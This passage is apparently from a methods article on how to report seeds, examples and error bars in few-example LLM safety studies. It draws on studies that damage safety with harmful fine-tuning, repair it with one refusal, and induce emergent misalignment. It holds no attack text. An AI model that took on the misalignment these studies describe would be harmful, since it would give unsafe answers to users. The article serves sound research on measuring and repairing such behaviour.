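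Yu and colleagues also used the seeds to withdraw weaker claims. The two methods differed by 0.03 points in how often the model answered harmless questions and by 0.11 points on an instruction-following test. Both gaps were smaller than the standard deviations across seeds, so the researchers treat them as noise and claim only that their method preserved these abilities.

The four main safety gains that the paper lists are only 3 to 10 times as large as the variation between seeds, using the paper's stated measure, the larger of the two standard deviations. The paper describes them as one to two orders of magnitude larger. One table entry is 0.001 ± 0.002, which implies that the harmful response rate could be negative, a problem that the guidelines reprinted in the paper warn against. The three separate results (0, 0 and 0.003) are more informative.

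The runs with different seeds also cover only Qwen, one of the three models in the main table, where each row is a single run. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gap on the same disguised requests was 2.9 points. If scores vary as much across seeds on Llama as on Qwen, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1.6^2 + 0.7^2}$, or about 1.7 points. The gap may well be real, but one run of each method isn't enough to establish it.

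### Means without a spread

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned models on advice that is sound in one setting and harmful in another. For example, a model trained to recommend keeping research data may also recommend keeping an app's private user data. They ran most experiments with three seeds and reported the mean.

Bakman and colleagues report only the mean of three runs, which is enough to support their largest effects. On questions about gender equality, the share of misaligned answers rose in all four models, from at most 3.4% before fine-tuning to at least 29.2% after it. But the mean is not enough to support their few-example result, in which mixing aligned examples from the affected field into the 1,000 training examples brought misalignment back to its starting level. On questions about physical safety,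 the Llama models needed only 10 such examples and the Qwen models 50. A mean of 20% could come from three runs near 20%, or from two runs at 10% and one at 40%. In the second case, a developer who relied on 10 examples would sometimes get a model much more misaligned than the mean suggests. Bakman and colleagues also don't state whether each seed used a different 10 examples, so the figure may describe just one set.

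### What the few-example studies report

The table covers the part of each study that compares examples, or the main result if the study used only one.

| Study | Examples tried | How chosen | Training seeds | Repeated samples | Intervals given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, He and colleagues (fine-tuning on one refusal) | 14 | One per harm category, plus three general refusals | One run each | One answer per request | None |
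| Pham and colleagues (safety examples mixed into harmless data) | Ten sets at each size, from 50 examples up | At random | Unclear whether they varied | Not stated | Yes, apparently over the ten sets |
| Wang, Yang and colleagues (reinforcement learning on one problem) | 14 | Eight from the top 17 of a ranking, six from lower down | One run each | One answer per question on MATH500 | None |
| Gao and colleagues (entropy minimisation on one problem) | One | Greatest variance in correctness | 16 in one experiment | Not stated | None for the headline scores |
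| Dunefsky (steering vector trained on one example) | Four, plus one of another kind | Author's own choice | One vector per example | 150 to 200 answers per question | None for the word counts |
| Shi and colleagues (steering vector trained on one image) | Not stated | At random | Not stated | Not stated | ± 3.11, not defined |
| Lin and colleagues (three demonstrations) | Two sets | By hand | No training | One answer, at temperature zero | None |
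| Zhao and colleagues (random demonstrations) | Three sets at each size | At random | No training | One test per set | Spread over the three sets |

None of the training studies in the table clearly crosses several examples with several seeds.

Random selection is also uncommon. Pham and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues drew several sets at random and reported the spread, so their results are the most useful for claims about how a typical set from their pools performs. Shi and colleagues also used a random image, but their result cannot support such claims because they did not define the ± or state how many images they drew.

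The studies differ in how they report poor results. Wang and colleagues and Zhang, He and colleagues list both weak and good examples, so readers can calculate the spread. Gao and colleagues give no results for other single problems, and Dunefsky gives no figures for the examples that did not seem to work.

### A minimal reporting list

A paper on a few-example intervention could let readers judge its results by reporting five things:

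- The candidate pool, including its size, its source and who or what wrote the examples. The paper should also print the exact text of the example it used.
- The selection rule, and whether the researchers applied it before seeing any test results.
- Every example tried, with its result, including the failures and any examples from early trials.
- The result of each run, labelled with its example and seed. A small table in an appendix is enough.
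- What each error bar covers (test questions, sampled answers, seeds, examples or some combination) and whether it shows a standard deviation, a standard error or a confidence interval.

The number of examples tried matters because the best of several looks better than it is. In the invented case used earlier, single runs with different examples and seeds have a variance of 53, of which the example accounts for 36. If a researcher runs ten examples once each, the best result will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations, or 11 percentage points, better than the mean. On average, only 36/53 of that advantage comes from the example, so rerunning the same example with a new seed would keep about 7.6 points and lose 3.6. Readers can correct for this only if they know how many examples were tried.

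Researchers have little incentive to list examples that failed, but venues can change that. NeurIPS's *2026 Reviewing Guidelines* let authors select "Negative Results" as a contribution type. A study showing that most refusals in a pool restore safety poorly would fit this category.

### The cost of more runs

Limited compute is a fair reason not to repeat a large training job several times, but a weak reason not to repeat most interventions that use one example. Zhang, He and colleagues needed 0.02 GPU-hours to repair Llama-2-7B-Chat, so repairing it with each of their 14 refusals under five seeds would take 1.4 GPU-hours.

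A better experiment would also damage the model again under each seed, because the order of the 100 harmful examples may affect how well a repair works. Five epochs on 100 examples take 50 times as many training passes as ten updates on one refusal. At the same speed per pass, each damaged model would take about one GPU-hour. The whole grid would then take six to seven GPU-hours of training, about a third of what *SHARD* used to train its largest model once.

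Testing would take more work than the repairs. With 330 requests per model, the 70 repaired models would produce 23,100 answers for a judge to score. A researcher could reduce the work by testing a few models on all the requests and the rest on a fixed random subset, and reporting which models were tested on which set.

Commercial fine-tuning services can also be cheap. At the price per training pair that Fraser and colleagues paid for GPT-4o-mini, a run on ten examples would cost about one cent. For averaged steering vectors and demonstrations, testing is the only part of trying another example that takes substantial resources.

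Reinforcement learning is the main exception. Wang and colleagues sampled up to about two million solutions in a single run on one problem. Using one problem instead of 1,209 does not reduce the compute such a run needs, and repeating all 14 problems under several seeds would be a large project. They could still repeat one strong and one weak problem under a few seeds and report every result. They could also list the examples they had already tried, which would require no new runs.

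## How many examples and seeds a claim needs

The number of runs a study needs depends on its claim. One good result can support the claim that a particular refusal repairs a damaged model, but not that refusals usually do or that tuning on a refusal works better than steering.

| Claim | Examples | Seeds | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| This example produces the effect | One | Several, all new since the example was chosen | Fresh ones, not used to choose the example |
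| Examples from this pool usually produce it | Random draws from a stated pool, up to 59 if "usually" means 95% | A different seed for each example | The same for every run |
| Method A beats method B | The same random draws for both methods | The same for both, where the seed has the same role | The same for both |

### One run is one observation

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model on one refusal and tests it on 500 harmful requests. The 500 answers give a fairly precise estimate of that model's harmful response rate. But they are only one observation of the method, and testing another 5,000 requests would not add a second, because all the answers depend on the same example and seed.

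In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark named this problem the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells a thought experiment by Coleman that Clark used to illustrate it, about whether people score higher on a task with nouns or with verbs. One experimenter picks some nouns and verbs at random, tests many people and finds a significant advantage for nouns. A second experimenter picks other words and finds a significant advantage for verbs. Each result would probably hold for new participants given the same words, but neither supports a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general, because the analysis treated the chosen words as if they were the only ones.

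The training examples in a few-example study correspond to the words in a language experiment, and the test questions correspond to the participants. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments with no real effect. In extreme cases, tests that accounted for variation only between participants or only between words gave false positives at least ten times as often as they should have. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) describes the same mistake in studies that treat one sampled answer as typical of a prompt.

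Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a correction for test questions that come in groups, or clusters, such as several questions about one passage. Subtract the overall average from the score on each question, and let $d_c$ be the total of these differences in cluster $c$. With $n$ questions altogether, the clustered standard error is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c d_c^2}$$

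The clustered standard error is larger than the ordinary one when scores in the same cluster tend to be high or low together, because their deviations from the mean add up instead of cancelling. If every cluster contains one question, the two standard errors are almost equal. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points and an ordinary one of 0.44.

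The same formula works when each cluster is a training example. Zhang, He and colleagues tried 11 category refusals, and the repaired models had an average harmful response rate of 7.4%, based on 330 answers from each model. Treating all 3,630 answers as independent gives a standard error of 0.4 percentage points, while clustering them by refusal gives about 1.7 points. The clustered figure still leaves out error from the choice of requests, because every model answered the same 330. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends a statistical model with separate random effects for sessions and test items. Here, the refusals would take the place of the sessions.

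Survey statisticians describe the cost of clustering with the design effect, the factor by which it multiplies the variance of an average. With $m$ answers per cluster and a correlation of $\rho$ between answers in the same cluster,

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

For the 11 refusals, $\rho$ is only about 0.046, but with 330 answers per refusal the design effect is 16. The 330 answers from one repaired model therefore provide about as much information about the average refusal as one answer from each of 20 models repaired with different refusals. Testing the one model on an unlimited number of requests would raise that 20 only to $1/\rho$, or about 22.

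Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect on GSM-Symbolic, a mathematics test that generates many versions of each problem from a template. A small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points between draws when the 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten. Ordinary 95% intervals did not widen to reflect the larger variation and contained the true score only 51% of the time.

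Corrections that use only the study's own data fail when there are very few clusters. In Qiu's study, resampling whole templates raised coverage to 85% with ten templates. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 code repositories, the equivalent method gave 53% coverage when the tasks came from two repositories and 0% when they came from one. A study of one training example has the same problem as the one-repository test, because its data can't show how much another example would have changed the result.

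Qiu estimates the missing variation from earlier results. On SWE-bench, data from ten earlier systems predicted, to within 3% for a typical new system, how much concentrating the tasks in two or more repositories would increase the spread. A researcher who can use only one refusal could likewise use the standard deviation of 5.8 points from the 11 category refusals as an estimate. This would be a rough guide at best, since those results come from one damaged model and another could respond quite differently, but it is better than assuming the examples don't matter.

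### Showing that one example works

One run is enough to support an existence claim if the test is large and the researcher compares the result with the untreated model. Such a claim can be important, because one clear case disproves a general rule. Dunefsky's steering vectors, for instance, showed that emergent misalignment doesn't require thousands of training examples.

The size of the test limits how low a harmful response rate the researcher can claim. If a model's true rate is $q$, the chance of no harmful answers to $n$ independent questions is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound of

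$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a model gives no harmful answers to 330 requests, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.9%. With 20 requests, the bound is 14%, so a perfect score on a small test is only weak evidence that the rate is low.

Papers usually imply the stronger claim that the example would work again if someone repeated the training. Testing this claim requires new seeds. If each seed succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ seeds all succeed is $p^n$. If all $n$ do succeed, the 95% lower bound on $p$ is $0.05^{1/n}$.

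| Runs, all successful | 95% lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 14 | 81% |
| 59 | 95% |

An example that fails on more than half of seeds can still succeed on three seeds in a row. Showing that an example works on most seeds takes at least five successes in a row.

The seed barely affects full fine-tuning on one refusal, so repairing the same damaged model with five different seeds gives nearly the same result five times. A researcher testing such a repair should therefore also damage the model again under each new seed. Any claim about the repair also applies only to the conditions tested. In the rerun by Li, He and colleagues, the refusal that fully repaired Llama 3.1 after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples did almost nothing after 1,000.

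### Showing that a typical example works

To make a typical-case claim, a researcher has to draw examples at random from a pool and describe the pool. The bounds in the table above then apply to examples as well as seeds. If each randomly drawn refusal gets its own seed and all 14 runs succeed, at least 81% of combinations of refusal and seed should succeed, with 95% confidence. One failure among the 14 lowers the bound to 70%. To claim a success rate of at least 95%, the researcher needs 59 successes and no failures.

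At 0.02 GPU-hours each, 59 one-refusal repairs of Llama-2-7B-Chat would take only about 1.2 GPU-hours. Testing each repaired model on 330 requests would produce 19,470 answers to judge. Damaging the model afresh for each repair would take much more compute, about 59 GPU-hours by the earlier estimate, so a researcher might damage it under five or ten seeds and spread the refusals across the resulting models. The bounds would then be somewhat too optimistic, because repairs of the same damaged model are not independent.

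The bounds don't apply to examples picked by hand, or to a random draw in which the researcher replaced a bad example. Of the 14 refusals that Zhang, He and colleagues chose by category, eight left a harmful response rate of at most 5%. If the 14 had been drawn at random, the 95% interval for the share of refusals that do this well would run from 29% to 82%, which is too wide to show whether most refusals do.

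A claim that covers only a small pool of examples is slightly easier to support. Qiu's calculations include a finite-population correction, which multiplies the variance between sources by $1 - n/N$ when the researcher draws $n$ of $N$ sources without replacement. Testing 59 of 256 candidate refusals would reduce that part of the variance by 23%, and testing all 256 would remove it. The correction doesn't apply to a claim about refusals in general, because the 256 are only a sample of them.

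Sometimes the average result is more useful than the share of successes. The usual 95% interval for an average of a few runs is the t-interval, which is wider than a normal interval because a small sample gives a poor estimate of the standard deviation. The table gives its half-width, the distance from the average to either end.

| Runs | Half-width in standard deviations | Half-width if the standard deviation is 5.8 points |
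|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.0 | 52 points |
| 3 | 2.5 | 14 points |
| 5 | 1.2 | 7 points |
| 10 | 0.7 | 4 points |

Going from two runs to five helps far more than going from five to ten. Two runs can show that a result is unstable, but they are almost useless for estimating an average.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, three seeds of the same Greek fine-tuning recipe scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, which gives an average of 73.8% and a t-interval of about 63% to 85%. Before repeating the training with different seeds, the researchers had built five more training sets to fix what looked like a data problem. The differences they were interpreting were all smaller than the 7.7-point gap between the best and worst seeds.

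### Showing that one method beats another

When two methods are tested with different examples, part of the difference in their results may come from the examples. Using the same examples for both removes much of this variation, because an example that is unusually good for one method will often be good for the other. For each example, the researcher subtracts one method's result from the other's, then analyses these differences.

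The same idea applies to test questions. If two models have standard errors $\text{SE}_A$ and $\text{SE}_B$, and their scores on individual questions have correlation $r$, the standard error of the difference in their averages is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_A\text{SE}_B}$$

With equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance. This requires no extra testing, only the results for each question.

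Power is the chance that a study detects a real difference of a given size. To detect a difference $\delta$ between two models, Miller gives the number of test questions as

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2 \left(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\omega^2$ is the variance across questions of the true difference between the models, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances from sampling each model's answers, and $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of answers per question. For 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, the first factor is 7.85.

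Miller calculates that detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions, assuming no sampling noise, scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a correlation of 0.5 between the models. The calculation appears to contain a slip, because under those assumptions $\omega^2$ should be $1/12$, not $1/9$, and the answer should be 727. Either figure is far above the eight questions common in studies of emergent misalignment, although those studies look for much larger effects.

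The formula can also be used to plan a few-example study, with $n$ as the number of examples and $K$ as the number of seeds per example. Suppose the choice of example changes each method's result by a standard deviation of 6 points, but changes the difference between the methods by only 4. Suppose also that each method has an independent seed effect of 3 points, and that the researcher wants to detect a 5-point difference. (These numbers are invented.)

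| Design | Examples needed | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| Different examples for each method, one seed each | 29 per method | 58 |
| Same examples for both, one seed each | 11 | 22 |
| Same examples for both, five seeds each | 7 | 70 |

Pairing cuts the work by more than half. Adding seeds to each example reduces the number of examples but more than triples the number of runs, so it makes sense only when new examples are scarce. The formula uses a normal approximation, so adding two or three examples would be sensible with samples this small.

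Repeated answers to the same question have diminishing returns for the same reason. In one of Miller's examples, a second answer per question reduces the variance of a model's score by a third, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because doing so can change the behaviour being studied. For example, if a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly at temperature 1 varies evenly from one third to 1 across questions, its average score will be 67% at temperature 1 and 75% at temperature zero.

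Two methods being compared should use the same seeds only if the seed has the same role in each. Two LoRA methods can start from identical random matrices, for example, but a training seed has no counterpart in an averaged steering vector. Using the same examples removes the differences that affect both methods equally, but it doesn't remove the variation that arises when an example suits one method better than the other, so the study still needs several examples. Psychologists have similarly debated how far careful matching of words makes Clark's statistical correction for word lists unnecessary. Raaijmakers et al. (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, contributed to that discussion by responding to what they saw as misconceptions about Clark's argument.

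If the training data is fixed and only the seed varies, an unpaired comparison needs about

$$n = 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

seeds per method, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, applies this to a standard deviation of 5 points. At 80% power, detecting a 5-point difference takes 16 seeds per method, a 3-point difference 44 and a 2-point difference 99. Verma warns that $\sigma$ has to come from separate training runs. The variation between versions saved during one run, or between test questions, measures something else.

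For the Greek recipe, the same formula at 90% power gives 11 seeds per method to detect a difference of 6.3 points and 40 to detect 3.2 points. Both figures assume a standard deviation of 4.4 points, estimated from only three runs. That estimate is so uncertain that the number of seeds needed to detect 6.3 points could be anywhere from 3 to about 400. It would be better to plan such a study in stages, starting with five or ten seeds to get a usable estimate of the standard deviation.

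With very few pairs, a method can win every one and the result can still fall short of statistical significance. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a software library whose tests include the paired permutation test. Its null hypothesis is that the two methods are equivalent, so each difference was equally likely to have the opposite sign. With $n$ pairs there are $2^n$ sign patterns, and the smallest possible two-sided p-value is $2/2^n$, which is 0.25 for three pairs, 0.063 for five and 0.031 for six. If method A beats method B in all five pairs, this test still can't give a p-value below 0.05. A t-test can, but only by assuming that the differences are roughly normal, which is hard to check with five of them.

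Comparing many methods or examples raises the requirement further. Chandrahas reanalysed the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions. After correction for all 36 possible comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were not significant. These three gaps ranged from 0.8 to 1.3 points. The published table gave only total scores, so the analysis could not compare the models' answers question by question and may have missed some real differences.

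Ranking 14 refusals would involve 91 comparisons. Under the correction that Chandrahas used, at least one p-value would have to be below 0.05/91, or 0.00055, before any difference counted as significant. Reaching that threshold with the permutation test would take at least 12 paired runs of each refusal. Most studies would do better to estimate how much the refusals vary than to rank them exactly.

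### Choosing the best candidate

If ten candidates are equally good and their measured results differ only through normally distributed noise, the best will on average look 1.5 standard deviations better than the mean, and the best of 100 will look 2.5 better. With a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between seeds, these apparent advantages would be 4.6 and 7.5 points.

The usual remedy is to choose the candidate on one set of test questions and report its result on another. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (Jordan, 2023) shows why this is necessary. Jordan trained a small image classifier 60,000 times, changing only the seed, and split the 10,000 test images in half. The runs in the top quarter on the first half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the second, so their advantage on the first half was almost entirely luck.

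Small test sets make the problem worse. Verma describes a version of a search agent that scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions from one source and 41.7% on about 36 from another. With 500 questions from each source, it scored 55.6% and 35.0%. A score from 36 questions is uncertain by about 16 points in either direction, so the ranking of similar versions on such a test depends largely on which questions it includes.

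Testing on new questions removes only the luck that came from the original questions. If the model trained on the best candidate example had a favourable seed, it will do well on the new questions too. That is fine if the researcher intends to use that particular model, but a claim about the example also requires training on it again with new seeds.

Selection also uses data that researchers often don't count. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) pointed out that many methods described as few-shot had relied on large validation sets to choose prompts and training settings. They tested how well selection works with only the few training examples. For each of 41 types of factual question, they compared up to 16 prompt wordings, using five examples and nine models, the largest being GPT-3.

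Cross-validation and minimum description length are two rules for choosing a prompt using only a few examples. Cross-validation leaves out one example at a time and measures how well the model predicts it from the others. Minimum description length measures how well the model predicts each example from the ones before it. In one study, the prompts chosen by these rules were on average 5 to 7 points less accurate than the best prompt, and closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. For most model sizes, cross-validation had only about a 56% chance of choosing a better prompt than random selection. Raising the number of examples to 40 did not clearly help.

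Part of the gap to the best prompt is probably luck, because Perez and colleagues seem to have chosen the best prompt using the same test results they reported for it. The models are also long out of date. But the weak advantage over a random prompt doesn't depend on the comparison with the best prompt, and five examples still contain too little information to rank a dozen similar options.

Perez and colleagues recommend counting every example that influenced any choice, including validation examples, and evaluating the final method on the test set only once, if possible. By this count, if a researcher chooses a single refusal to train on by testing candidates on 300 labelled requests, the method has used 301 examples, and a fair comparison would be with a method that trains on all 301.

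### When one seed is enough

Jordan's experiments are the best argument for running a method only once. In the longest training runs, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points between seeds. Nearly all of this variation came from the limited number of test images. Each trained model made its errors almost independently, so one model might get a few more of these images right without being any better on new ones.

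To separate real differences in quality from this kind of noise, Jordan subtracts the variance that independent errors would produce:

$$\hat{\sigma}^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(\text{Var}(\text{err}_S) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{Var}(\text{err}_i)\right)$$

Here $\text{err}_S$ is a model's error rate on the test set, $\text{err}_i$ is 1 if it gets question $i$ wrong and 0 otherwise, and the variances are across seeds. The result estimates how much the models would differ on unlimited similar questions. For the longest training, the estimated standard deviation was only 0.03 points. Jordan also proves that, for two-class problems, the variance on a test set is about the error rate divided by $2n$ if the models' disagreements reflect their true error rates and the real differences between them are small. Under these conditions, a researcher could predict the noise without repeating the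 training.

The argument fails in three situations that Jordan identifies, and few-example interventions can involve all of them:

- Training is short. After four passes through the data instead of 64, real differences between seeds had a standard deviation of 0.52 points.
- Fine-tuning is unstable. On a paraphrase task, the standard deviation was 0.21 points for the smaller version of BERT and 2.08 for the larger one, which is the kind of instability that Dodge and colleagues had found.
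- The test differs from the training data. ImageNet models varied by 0.03 points on ordinary photographs and 0.26 on sketches.

A model trained on one refusal about computer security and then tested on questions about drugs, weapons and fraud has had very little training and faces very unfamiliar questions. Adding data does not always make a single run more reliable. *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026), a study of Bayesian deep learning, describes how the variance between runs can rise sharply at certain training-set sizes as the data grows.

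Verma argues more narrowly that one seed can be enough when measurements within the run show that the result can't vary much. His example is EAGLE-3, which speeds up text generation by guessing words ahead. He measured how many words it guessed correctly on many prompts, found little variation between prompts or temperatures, and put the uncertainty at about two points.

This works because the technique and the model were already fixed, so many prompts provide many separate measurements of the same thing. It doesn't work for training, because measuring one trained model doesn't show how a second would have turned out. Each of the three Greek models, including the one that scored almost eight points lower than the others, would have had an error bar of about 3.4 points based on its test questions. Verma makes the same distinction and does not accept a single seed as evidence for a small gain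 from training or for a claim that a method is stable.

A single training seed is reasonable for full fine-tuning on one example without dropout, so the researcher can use every run to test a different example, as with demonstrations and averaged steering vectors. LoRA and trained steering vectors need several seeds until someone has shown that the seed hardly matters for that method and model.

### Small samples and individual results

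Many error bars use the normal approximation, which is based on the central limit theorem (CLT) and takes the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this is unsafe with fewer than a few hundred data points. They simulated 80,000 sets of test results with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, so that they knew each model's true accuracy. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often.

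The approximation fails when every result is the same. If five runs out of five succeed, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval is 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, a better approximation for proportions, is 57% to 100%. The exact interval, which guarantees at least 95% coverage, is 48% to 100%. Both are two-sided, so their lower ends differ from the one-sided bound of 55% given earlier.

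Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, because the exact interval is often wider than necessary. Their Bayesian method initially treats every success rate as equally likely, an assumption that matters when there are few runs. After three successes in three runs, the Bayesian method gives a one-sided lower bound of 47%, while the exact method gives 37%. The exact bound seems the better choice for claiming that a safety method is reliable, because it doesn't depend on an assumption about how often such methods work.

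They accept that the normal approximation is adequate for large tests, but argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse there. Miller recommends the approximation with large tests in mind. For a few-example intervention, the sample size that matters is usually the number of runs. A study with 500 test questions and five examples has a large sample for estimating each model's score but a very small one for estimating the method's effect.

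The t-interval handles small samples better, but it also assumes roughly normal results. Harmful response rates often violate this assumption, because many runs may end at or near 0% while a few end much higher. For example, an interval with an average of 3% and a half-width of 5 points would include negative rates.

Up to about 20 runs are easy to plot individually, and the plot shows detail that a mean with an error bar would hide. One clear layout gives each example a column of dots and each seed its own symbol. Columns at different heights suggest an example effect, and a wide scatter within each column suggests a seed effect or noise. Plotting every result is especially important when any run hits 0% or 100%, or when the results might fall into two groups.

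The Greek results may be such a case. Two of the three scores are within 0.2 points of each other, the third is more than seven points lower, and no run is near the average of 73.8%. The paper suggests that about one run in three fails this way. That is plausible, but one failure in three runs is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 1% to 91%.
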